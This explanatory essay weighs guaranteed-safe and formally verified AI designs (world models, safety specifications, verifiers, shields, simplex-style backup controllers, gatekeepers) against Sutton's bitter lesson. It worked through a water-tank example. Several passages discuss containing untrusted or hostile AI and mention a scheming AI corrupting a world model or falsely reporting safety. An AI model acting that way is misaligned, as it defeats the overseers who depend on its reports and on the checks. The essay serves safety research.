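# Guaranteed-safe and formally verified AI as a bet against the bitter lesson

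## What does it mean to bet against the bitter lesson?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computation end up beating methods that rest on human knowledge of the problem. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs that rely on such knowledge. People write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a statement of what counts as safe, and a checking program lets the AI's outputs through only when it can show that they comply. Anyone who backs such a design for powerful AI is betting on hand-built structure, which has a poor record in the field. How reckless this is depends on which version of the bet they make.

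### Sutton's essay

The essay draws on four fields. In chess, the methods that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but success came about twenty years after chess, from large-scale search combined with self-play, in which a program learns how promising a position is by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. Early computer vision methods looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks keep little more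 than convolution (running the same small filter across the whole image) and a few invariances, and they perform much better.

Sutton attributes the bitter lesson to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher planning a single project treats computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to put more knowledge into it. That works for a while, but over a period only slightly longer than the project, far more computation becomes available, and the knowledge-heavy program is too complicated to make good use of it.

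The bitter lesson implies that researchers should invest in search and learning, which seem to keep improving however much computation they get. They should also stop building in their own ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these things are endlessly complex, and build in only "meta-methods" that can discover them. This second piece of advice is awkward for guaranteed-safe AI, which requires people to write down many such ideas.

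The essay conflates a historical claim with a forecast. The claim is that knowledge-heavy methods in these fields led for a time and then lost, and the forecast is that this will keep happening. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) similarly distinguishes a "soft" reading, which is about the historical record, from a "hard" reading, which is that scale is all anyone needs.

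The essay gets the history broadly right but simplifies it. In rough notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second but also scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. Deep Blue's builders said that one of these features, about rooks behind pawns, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that the self-taught methods of the 2010s would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried them in 1997. Language models are even less clear-cut. Sutton himself, in a September 2025 podcast remark that Rogers quotes, called them a way of using massive computation and also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

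Sutton's forecast has no date. Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means five years, twenty or a hundred, which matters a great deal to someone who has to choose a design now. He also doubts its scope, since nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. Sutton's four fields judged programs by performance, such as games won, words recognised or images labelled correctly, and nobody earned credit for proving that a program would never do some particular thing. The record therefore provides little evidence about safety work in which the proof is part of what the customer is buying.

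### Guaranteed safety and formal verification

Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification. The guarantee may be a proof of safety or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They object that current practice relies on testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They take civil engineering as their standard. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The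 proposal doesn't restrict how developers produce the AI inside the system, which can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Formal verification, the strongest way of supplying such a guarantee, means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case its model covers. For example, testing a sorting program on a million lists shows only that it works on those lists, while a proof covers every list. As Kleppmann (2025) describes in *Prediction*, programmers write a formal specification in a language such as Lean or Isabelle, then prove that the code always satisfies it, even in odd cases nobody thought to test. Teams have done this for an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, but Kleppmann finds the practice uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided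 Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on proof-writing by AI, attributes its rarity to the expert effort each project has required.

A proof also guarantees only what follows from its premises. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and argues that much of the difficulty lies in the gaps between them. The gap between implementation and reality is small for a sorting program, but a proof about an AI that controls a power grid relies on a mathematical model of the grid, and someone has to vouch for that model's accuracy.

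### The safety tax

The safety tax, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the performance lost, or the extra money or time spent, in choosing a safe design over the best unrestricted one. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes two extremes: with no tax, there is no reason to deploy the unsafe version, and with the maximum tax, the safe version loses all its performance.

Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides alignment taxes into lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment. It proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation the safer model needs to match its rival. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and the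 work initially took about nine months. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers.

The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because the raw model had not been trained to help them. Guaranteed-safe designs probably cannot count on a negative tax. A strict verifier has to reject every action it cannot show to be safe, including harmless ones, so the method loses some performance. Experts also have to produce a model and a specification before anyone can deploy the system.

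### Two ways to bet

According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax, which are to reduce it or to get people to accept it. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI divide in much the same way, and some do both.

Those who hope to reduce the tax bet that the hand-structured design will perform as well as its rivals. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach could plausibly deliver guarantees "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". One reason is that its costs can be spread across models. A developer who relies on thorough testing must presumably repeat it for each new model, whereas a good specification and a verifier that scales could be reused at a much lower marginal cost. They also expect AI to do much of the work of proof. Finally, they note that a description of a domain can be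 far simpler than skill in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. If that holds generally, the hand-written part can stay small while the learned part grows. This bet conflicts with Sutton's forecast, and it fails if the hand-built part becomes a bottleneck and the guaranteed system falls behind.

Backers of the deliberate bet grant that the guaranteed system may be slower, more cautious or less capable than an unrestricted one, and say that people should choose it anyway. One example of such a loss is in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists research on turning parts of what a network has learned into formally verified code. It describes this as a form of capability reduction, because only some of the knowledge survives the transfer. A physicist could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm that she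 had discovered, but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother. The first bet requires engineering that loss away, whereas backers of the deliberate bet can accept it.

So a person can agree with all of Sutton's essay and still make the deliberate bet. But the essay suggests the performance penalty could grow. A buyer can plan around a constant penalty of 10%. If hand-built structure plateaus while general methods keep improving, the penalty grows with every generation of hardware, and a buyer who accepts today's penalty may well refuse the larger one in ten years. Leike raises a related worry about AI systems that help to align their successors, where performance penalties could compound from one generation to the next. The deliberate bet needs a reason strong enough to justify the penalty as it grows, and that reason depends on how much of AI the bet is meant to cover.

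### Three sizes of the deliberate bet

The narrowest version of the bet is that buyers in safety-critical fields will accept the safety tax. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, made the commercial case in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said many businesses feel pressed to adopt AI but cannot get the robustness they need from it. Either their staff have to double-check everything, which cancels the gain, or their clients rule the technology out from the start. When clients rule it out, the alternative to a guaranteed system is no AI, and even a rather mediocre guaranteed system can be better than that. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann named energy-grid balancing, supply-chain management and clinical-trial design as fields of this kind, with benefits in the hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

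For the narrow claim to hold, the field must be regular enough for people to model it accurately, and a rare failure must harm the buyer more than a daily shortfall in performance. Cheaper forms of assurance must also be inadequate. This last condition is probably the least likely to last, because unrestricted systems get more reliable too. Timing is a separate problem. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says there is some truth in the view that people will spend what safety requires once AI enters critical applications, but warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes.

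Under the middle claim, the proofs cover the software around a general AI rather than the AI itself. That software includes the gatekeeper, a verifier that stands between the untrusted AI and the world and passes only outputs it has checked. On this view, such software is worth building even if nobody ever proves anything about the AI. *Containment Verification* (2026) represents the AI in the programming language Dafny as a procedure with an empty body, so the theorem must hold for any action of the permitted type that the procedure might return. A more capable or more hostile model does not weaken the result, because the theorem assumes nothing about the model's abilities or aims. For example, if the policy forbids writing outside one folder, then within the software that the proof describes, no sequence of requests from the AI can produce such a write.

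But a file inside the permitted folder can still contain terrible advice. The method also relies on ordinary sandboxing to protect the hardware and the lower layers of software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components. The middle claim therefore holds only if a good share of the danger passes through interfaces that a specification can describe, break-ins and escapes would do enough damage to justify the proofs, and the AI remains useful behind the barrier. No one has to model society for this. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that verified cybersecurity, geofencing and remote kill switches may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not.

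Those most ambitious proposals support the broad claim that general AI itself should be deployed only behind such guarantees. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposed a toolkit of safety measures for channelling the potential of any frontier AI, with a gatekeeper at its centre. Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes its original aim as a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers that others can verify. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should bear the burden of proving safety to at least the standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear plants, and that experimental tests alone would not be enough.

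A great deal has to be true for this bet to make sense. Unrestricted general AI must be dangerous enough that giving up some of its benefits is the smaller loss. Somebody must write a specification of harm with no gaps that a strong optimiser could exploit. The world model must also cover people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly. They propose that the model allow for a set of possible behaviours and that plans be safe under each of them. This protects the guarantee but makes the system less useful, because the verifier must refuse any plan that is unsafe under even one of those behaviours.

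Finally, every serious developer has to accept the rule, since one that declines keeps the performance the others have given up. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, argued in The Cognitive Revolution interview that guarantees could make agreement easier, because rivals who distrust each other can inspect how a guarantee was produced. This plausibly explains how an agreement could work between parties who already want one, but it gives the leading developer little reason to join.

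## How does a guaranteed-safe system work?

The narrow, middle and broad claims all rely on the same division into world model, safety specification and verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues trace this division back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. Dalrymple and colleagues' own contribution is to sort the modern variants by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

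### From proposal to action

The learned component receives observations and proposes an output, such as a valve setting, a driving manoeuvre or a piece of code. The verifier uses the world model to predict the output's possible results and checks them against the safety specification. If all of them are acceptable, or the probability of an unacceptable one is below an agreed limit, the output takes effect. Otherwise, the system blocks it and a backup controller acts instead.

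The design needs a world model because harm depends on an output's effects. Without one, a verifier can check only rules about the output itself, for instance that a dose never exceeds ten milligrams. It can't check whether that dose would hurt a particular patient, because that depends on the patient. The model needs to describe only the things the specification mentions and whatever influences them.

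*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate of this kind that also handles rejections. When its verifier rejects a proposal outright, the controller substitutes a repair that has passed the same check. As in *Containment Verification*, the safety proof assumes nothing about the quality of the learned component. The controller also uses a learned estimate of value, but the proof doesn't depend on that estimate, so errors in it can't let a forbidden action through. The proof does assume that an acceptable repair always exists, which designers have to ensure by other means.

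Dalrymple and colleagues grade the three trusted parts on separate scales. For world models, level 0 means having no world model. Higher levels include black-box simulators, then learned causal models, as in Bengio's Scientist AI, and then models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a faithful simplification of physical law. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Level 3 on that scale is hand-written rules for a few tractable properties. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, most of which are kinds of testing. Only the top three provide strong guarantees, because only at those levels does anyone know how much remains unchecked or the maximum probability of failure. One system can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its own sensors and a loose model of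 the people nearby.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI sets the inflow to a water tank that holds 100 units and now contains 90. The engineers know only that households draw between 2 and 5 units a minute. The AI proposes an inflow of *u* units a minute for the next minute. If the valve then has to close, it takes another minute to do so, during which water still flows in at *u*. The specification is that the tank must not overflow.

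The verifier must use the lowest demand, since that leaves the most water in the tank. Over two minutes the level rises by at most 2(*u* − 2), so the check is 90 + 2(*u* − 2) ≤ 100. The highest inflow that passes is 7.

| Demand in the model | Proposed inflow | Worst level in the model | Verdict | True demand | Level after two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 7 | 100 | approved | 4 | 96 |
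| 2 to 5 | 8 | 102 | refused | 4 | 98, had it run |
| 3 to 5 | 8 | 100 | approved | 4 | 98 |
| 2 to 5 | 7 | 100 | approved | 1 | 102 |

An inflow of 8 fails the check, although with a true demand of 4 the level would have reached only 98, so the refusal prevented nothing. An operator who knew that demand was exactly 4 could have run the inflow at 9. The guarantee therefore lowers the maximum inflow by two units a minute, which is the safety tax in this case. If the engineers can establish that demand never drops below 3, the tax shrinks because the limit rises to 8. With a valve that closed instantly, the limit would be 12 even under the original demand range.

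In the last row of the table, demand falls to 1, which the model rules out, and the approved inflow of 7 overflows the tank. The verifier's arithmetic was correct and the proof was valid, but the proof applies only when demand stays at 2 or more.

A range of 2 to 5 is a sound overapproximation if it includes every value demand can really take, even if it also includes some it can't. If demand at this hour never drops below 3.5, the model is still sound, but loose. A model that fixed demand at 4 would be more precise on most days but useless for a guarantee. Loose models are easier to get right, which makes this kind of modelling less hopeless than it first sounds, but the looser the model, the more harmless actions the verifier refuses.

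*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A learning program tries to save heating energy but isn't given the relationship between energy use and water level, and a shield stops it from flooding or emptying the tank. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would add 6 litres.

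To find such limits, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game of 602 states, in which the environment makes the worst move the model allows. The shield blocks every action after which the environment could force a violation, however late. It may therefore have to act early, as a car must brake well before a cliff edge. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because each action it blocks would be dangerous in some environment consistent with the model. Giving the learner more freedom would therefore require a better model.

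Most of the computation a shield needs can happen in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes a shield before training starts, from an ordinary Python script. In its demonstrations, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava or dodges an opponent. The tool can write the mathematical model automatically because these small grid worlds are themselves programs, whereas a water company would have to build its own model.

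### Probability and plain ignorance

A range contains less information than a probability distribution. If steady demand were equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 5, an inflow of 8 would overflow the tank whenever demand was below 3, which is one time in three, and a verifier could compare that probability with a permitted risk. The range alone provides no such probability, since demand might be 2 every night or once in a century. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and computer scientists model it as nondeterminism, which means the verifier must check every possibility rather than average over them.

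The two often occur together. If the engineers can show only that the chance of demand below 3 is between 1% and 4%, the verifier has to use 4%. This can be expensive, but the alternative is to invent a distribution, and a bound computed from invented probabilities looks exact without being any safer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, this bound falls to about 87% over a day of 1,440 steps. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a flood, but only 87% is guaranteed. This is one reason to approve actions for short periods and then check again, although checking again helps only if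 it uses new evidence. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε by means other than proof.

### What counts as proof

The most familiar proof certificate is a logical proof, a string of symbols in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A few lines of algebra would be enough for the tank. Finding a long proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) therefore treats formal verification as a search problem. If a proof splits into two independent halves of 20 binary choices each, searching the halves separately cuts the number of candidates from about a trillion to about two million.

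The checker reads each line of a proof once and confirms that a rule permits it, which requires no search. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, that consists of 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. People can read a program that short, and if they understand it, they can trust its result without understanding the AI or even the proof.

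Some gates use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, in place of a finished proof. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a language model has to put each intended action into a strictly typed format instead of sending free text to the system it operates. A solver then tests whether the current state, the action and the safety axioms can all hold together, and the action counts as safe if they can. This test is reasonable when the state is fully known, but it would be too weak if the formula contained an unknown quantity. An inflow of 8 would pass because the tank is safe if demand is 4, even though a different demand might cause an overflow. To guarantee safety, the solver has to search for a demand that causes an overflow and prove that none exists.

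The usual certificate for a system that runs indefinitely is a barrier function, which gives every possible state a score. Every unsafe state must score above some threshold, the starting state must not, and no permitted step may take the score from at or below the threshold to above it. These conditions ensure that the system never becomes unsafe, and the checker has to consider only single steps to verify them. For the tank, a suitable score is the highest level the water could reach if the valve began closing now, with a threshold of 100. After a minute at an inflow of 7, the level is at most 95 and the score at most 100, but after a minute at 8, the level could be 96 and the score 102, which is above the threshold.

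When disturbances are random, a supermartingale does a similar job. It is a score that is never negative and whose expected value after the next step is no higher than its current value. If every unsafe state scores at least 1 and the starting state scores 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. This is because if more than 1% of runs reached a score of 1, the average score would have risen above 0.01.

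A neural network can learn these scores, so people don't have to invent them by hand. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) trains a network to act as the score, using samples of how the system moves, and then verifies it by bounding its output over whole intervals of values instead of testing single points. One example is a randomly disturbed pendulum that a second neural network tries to balance. If training goes badly, the certificate fails the check, so the system gets no guarantee rather than a false one. The method still needs equations for the pendulum. It is an open question which kinds of system can have both a formal model and a certificate, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* lists widening that range first among the questions for its toolkit.

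### The backup controller and black-box simplex

When a proposal is refused, the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road, for example, would be dangerous. The backup also takes over when monitoring shows that the world model is wrong, or when a time-limited approval runs out and the verifier can't renew it. In their driving example, the backup has its own, smaller specification and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

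Monitoring would not have prevented the flood, though. At an inflow of 7, the model predicts a level between 92 and 95 after one minute. With a true demand of 1, the gauge reads 96, and the monitor correctly detects that the model has failed. But the valve takes a minute to close, and by then the level has reached 102. The recovery plan relied on the same mistaken demand range as the approval. A spare margin of two units would have prevented the flood, but it would have meant holding the inflow to 6 every day.

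Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance but unverified controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing complicated new controllers without endangering the equipment. The safe controller doesn't have to be able to do the unverified one's job. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) keeps this division for learned controllers and uses calculations of where the system could go next to decide when to switch.

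The classic design requires a proof that the backup is safe and that the monitor switches in time. It confines the untrusted controller to an elliptical region of states from which the verified backup can recover, as *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes. For machines with linear dynamics, engineers can compute such a backup and switching rule directly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues observe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that no direct method exists for nonlinear machines, so their design does not require a verified backup.

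In black-box simplex, the advanced controller suggests a command at each step. A second controller, also unverified, extends it into a short plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe. A trusted decision module tests the plan against a model of the machine. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the test takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the last plan that passed. The module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so by induction it always has a safe plan to follow.

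The decision module only has to prove that the system can still recover after the next command. It doesn't have to prove what the advanced controller will do in an hour, which might be impossible for a neural network, so a check a few steps long can be enough. But Mehmood and colleagues also require the stored plan to be "permanently safe", meaning that the machine stays within its limits if it repeats the plan's last command for ever. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so they fly in non-intersecting circles until a human intervenes.

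The two-minute check on the tank works for the same reason, since the level can only fall once the valve is shut. If the specification also required that the tank never run dry, shutting the valve would no longer keep the system safe indefinitely. At a demand of 5 units a minute, a tank holding 90 units would be empty in 18 minutes. An electricity grid, which Ammann names as an early application, is harder still because it has to balance supply and demand continuously and has no safe state in which to stop.

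Mehmood and colleagues note that safety on its own is trivial to achieve, because a module that rejected every plan would be safe. They also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control when its commands are always recoverable, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Under these conditions, the safety tax is zero. In practice each condition can fail, and the module needs time to compute. Unlike a checker given a finished proof, the module receives no certificate and must work out the possible futures itself, within a fraction of a second if the machine is fast.

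Their demonstration sends 15 simulated F-16 aircraft across a circle, steered by imperfect neural networks. The networks cause a collision without the decision module, but with it, all 15 aircraft cross while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. They follow a pattern that resembles a roundabout, which nobody programmed. This is good evidence that a simple check can make bad controllers usable, but aircraft dynamics are among the better-understood things people might want an AI to handle.

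### Machines that demand a proof

In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, an AI must prove that an action meets a device's rules before the device will carry it out, so the device only has to check the proof. They call the rules "provable contracts" and want secure hardware to enforce them. A graphics processor would not run code without a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by fixing a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make those processors.

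Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a gatekeeper could sit in front of a neural network, but they expect the powerful systems that people eventually deploy to be ordinary verified programs. Neural networks would discover the knowledge and algorithms, and other AI would rewrite these as code with a proof attached. People would keep control of the specification and the checker. When it announced its programme, ARIA (2024) instead proposed a "gatekeeper" that is itself an AI and that advanced AI helps to build. The approaches are compatible only if the gatekeeper's certificates must still pass a small checker that people understand.

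Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from the rewriting. They argue that a neural network's advantage is its ability to learn, and that once it has found a good algorithm, conventional software can run that algorithm as efficiently. This holds only if somebody can extract the algorithm. The Singapore Consensus, however, counted the same kind of transfer as a reduction in capability. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI able to turn all of its own knowledge into code might already have to be as capable as a human, and by then the safeguard could come too late. They are prepared to pay for safety in any case, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when world output is about $105 trillion a year.

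They justify such sums with an argument from logic. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement true in every possible model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The inference is sound for a fully specified machine, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that the system has a flaw. A proof also doesn't protect anything outside the formal description. An attacker who shut off the households' supply, for example, could flood the tank without touching the verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the description down to the hardware, with sensors for heat, radiation and electric fields and chips that erase their keys when someone tampers with them. They acknowledge that no one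 has yet proved such sensors would catch every physically possible attack.

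## Which parts of the design does the bitter lesson count against?

Sutton argues against building human knowledge into a system to make it perform well when learning and search could do the same job with more computation, but this gives no reason to avoid writing down what the system is for. Deep Blue's builders had to supply the rules of chess and the definition of checkmate, and it was their advice about which moves are good that became outdated. The bitter lesson therefore counts against a part of a guaranteed-safe system only to the extent that the part uses human knowledge to improve performance rather than to state an aim.

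### The trained parts, the checker and the specification

The bitter lesson doesn't count against the learned component, since developers can train it however they like. The search for proofs is also well suited to large amounts of computation. A candidate proof either passes the checker or fails, so a program can make millions of attempts and learn from those that pass, much as a Go program learns from games it wins. AI provers have improved quickly in this way.

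People write the checker by hand, but it contains only rules of inference and gives no guidance on where to look for a proof. It stays the same however much computation the search uses. A verifier that receives no certificate, as in black-box simplex, does depend on human ingenuity, because someone has to find a way to simplify the calculation of possible futures. Learned methods can do much of that work, as they do with supermartingales, provided something still checks the result.

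The backup controller is hand-built, and Sutton's forecast implies that it will fall further and further behind the learned controller. The backup rarely acts, so the direct loss is small. But the verifier can approve only actions from which the backup can recover, so a weak backup restricts the learned controller all the time. In the water-tank example, a valve that closed instantly would have raised the permitted inflow from 7 to 12.

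A safety specification mostly states an aim. Ammann notes that it is usually narrower than a full account of what people want, because it defines the states a system must not enter and leaves performance to a separate objective. But some specifications contain knowledge disguised as an aim. A ten-milligram limit on doses is somebody's estimate of what poisons patients, and a system that knew a particular patient well might do better by exceeding it. Sutton's argument applies to such rules. Designers can instead specify the aim itself, that the patient must not be poisoned, but then they need a better world model.

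### The world model

A model of traffic, for example, would contain distances, vehicles and drivers with intentions, which are close to the things Sutton warned against building in. He accepted that an AI needs good approximations of these things, but said the search for them should be "by our methods, not by us". So his objection is to people writing the model, and it would not apply if a machine learned the model instead.

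Sutton had made a similar complaint eighteen years earlier, in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). He wrote that a programmer can accurately enter the consequences of every chess move, but that most everyday actions have uncertain and changing effects. If he takes a bagel to Leslie's office, for example, she may not be there. He objected that AI systems nevertheless relied on people to enter all such effects by hand, even though these might be most of the knowledge in the system. A guaranteed-safe design with a hand-written world model relies on people in the same way.

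The design's defenders can fairly reply that the written model is used only to decide which choices to block, whereas the old chess programs used human knowledge to choose the moves. Here, the learned component chooses, using whatever picture of the world it has acquired, so a crude written model doesn't make that component less skilled.

The written model can still make some of what the AI learns useless. Suppose the AI that runs the water tank discovers, from the weather and the television schedule, that demand tonight will stay at 4 or above. It could then safely set the inflow to 9. But the written model doesn't include the television schedule, so the verifier has to allow for a demand of 2 and rejects any inflow above 7. A larger network or a better proof search wouldn't raise that limit, because 7 is the highest inflow that is safe under the model. The AI can still choose cleverly among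 the inflows up to 7, but it can't use what it has learned about demand to justify a higher one until somebody adds that knowledge to the model.

### Can AI write the model?

Ammann reads the bitter lesson as an argument against hard-coded heuristics and for methods that scale well through parallel computation, such as learning and search. She thinks people misread it when they take it to doom symbolic methods in general. AI that helps with modelling and verification would itself use scalable methods like learning and search. It could draft parts of a model, suggest edits, search the scientific literature for hypotheses, or work out surprising consequences of a draft so that its human author notices a mistake.

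She also argues that a useful model can leave out a great deal. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to model, but an abstraction with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, the abstraction has no certified error bound. This is a serious gap in an argument about guarantees, because a robot can miss some balls and still win at table tennis.

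Her reading of the lesson seems right about the search for proofs and partly right about models. But she does not want AI to take over the modelling completely, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model the guarantee depends on. Ideally, people could still audit all of it. AI can write a model of any length, but people can vouch only for what they can understand, and more computation cannot remove that limit. Sutton objected to hand-maintained knowledge on these grounds, and summed up the limit in the maxim "Never program anything bigger than your head". AI assistance probably raises the limit a good deal, since reading a model is easier than writing one and different experts can audit different parts.

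How serious the limit is depends on the field. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann would compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a human body. She would clear the virus only if no pair could let it in. She says this is too hard for current capabilities and would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Even if an AI could reliably tell those therapies from the threats, the test would still reject them unless the AI could express the difference in a form that people could check.

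Ammann accepts that her approach suits fields that have a solid scientific basis and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it. To cover more fields, she proposes building many narrow applications with the same tools. This may work, but each application needs its own model, so the approach is competitive only if AI makes those models easy to build.

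### Checking against experience

Sutton's 2001 essays are an odd source of support for formal verification, because by "verification" he meant an AI checking its own knowledge. He argued that an AI can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can do this checking itself. He pointed out that Deep Blue's search checked whether a move led to a good position, but human tuners supplied its method of scoring positions. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring.

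In a note from the day before, Sutton (2001) applied the principle to robots. If a robot mistakes something for a doorway and can't get through, people will have to correct it unless it can recognise the failure and correct itself. A robot that can measure whether it has succeeded in sitting down can improve its own idea of what counts as a chair. Such a robot checks its model against the world, whereas a formal verifier checks an action against a model it takes as given.

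Only a check against experience can show that a model is wrong, as the gauge did when the tank flooded. But the evidence covers only the cases that have come up, and it may come too late. Trial and error is therefore a bad way to learn about reactor accidents, even though it works well for things like chairs.

Sutton wanted the AI to check itself, which makes sense when the purpose is to make it more competent. Guaranteed-safe designs keep the verifier separate from the AI because an AI with aims of its own could falsely report that all was well.

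The designs partly follow Sutton's approach when they monitor whether events match the model. But if the model has to stay auditable, people must approve any repair, which may be slow. Sutton gave a reason to expect this when he observed that knowledge is often compact to state but very complicated to verify. "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" is one sentence, but testing it involves finding the stairs, opening doors and recognising a lunchroom. Similarly, an engineer can write "demand stays between 2 and 5" in a few seconds but then need years of meter readings to justify it.

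### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, is pursuing a design called Scientist AI, in which training produces the world model. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, also at LawZero, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting. They want to limit the goals and the means while making the system as intelligent as possible. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

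The fullest account of the design so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). The first step it describes is rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded only as something somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses the design, gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The data record only that the company made the statement, leaving the system to assess whether the product is safe.

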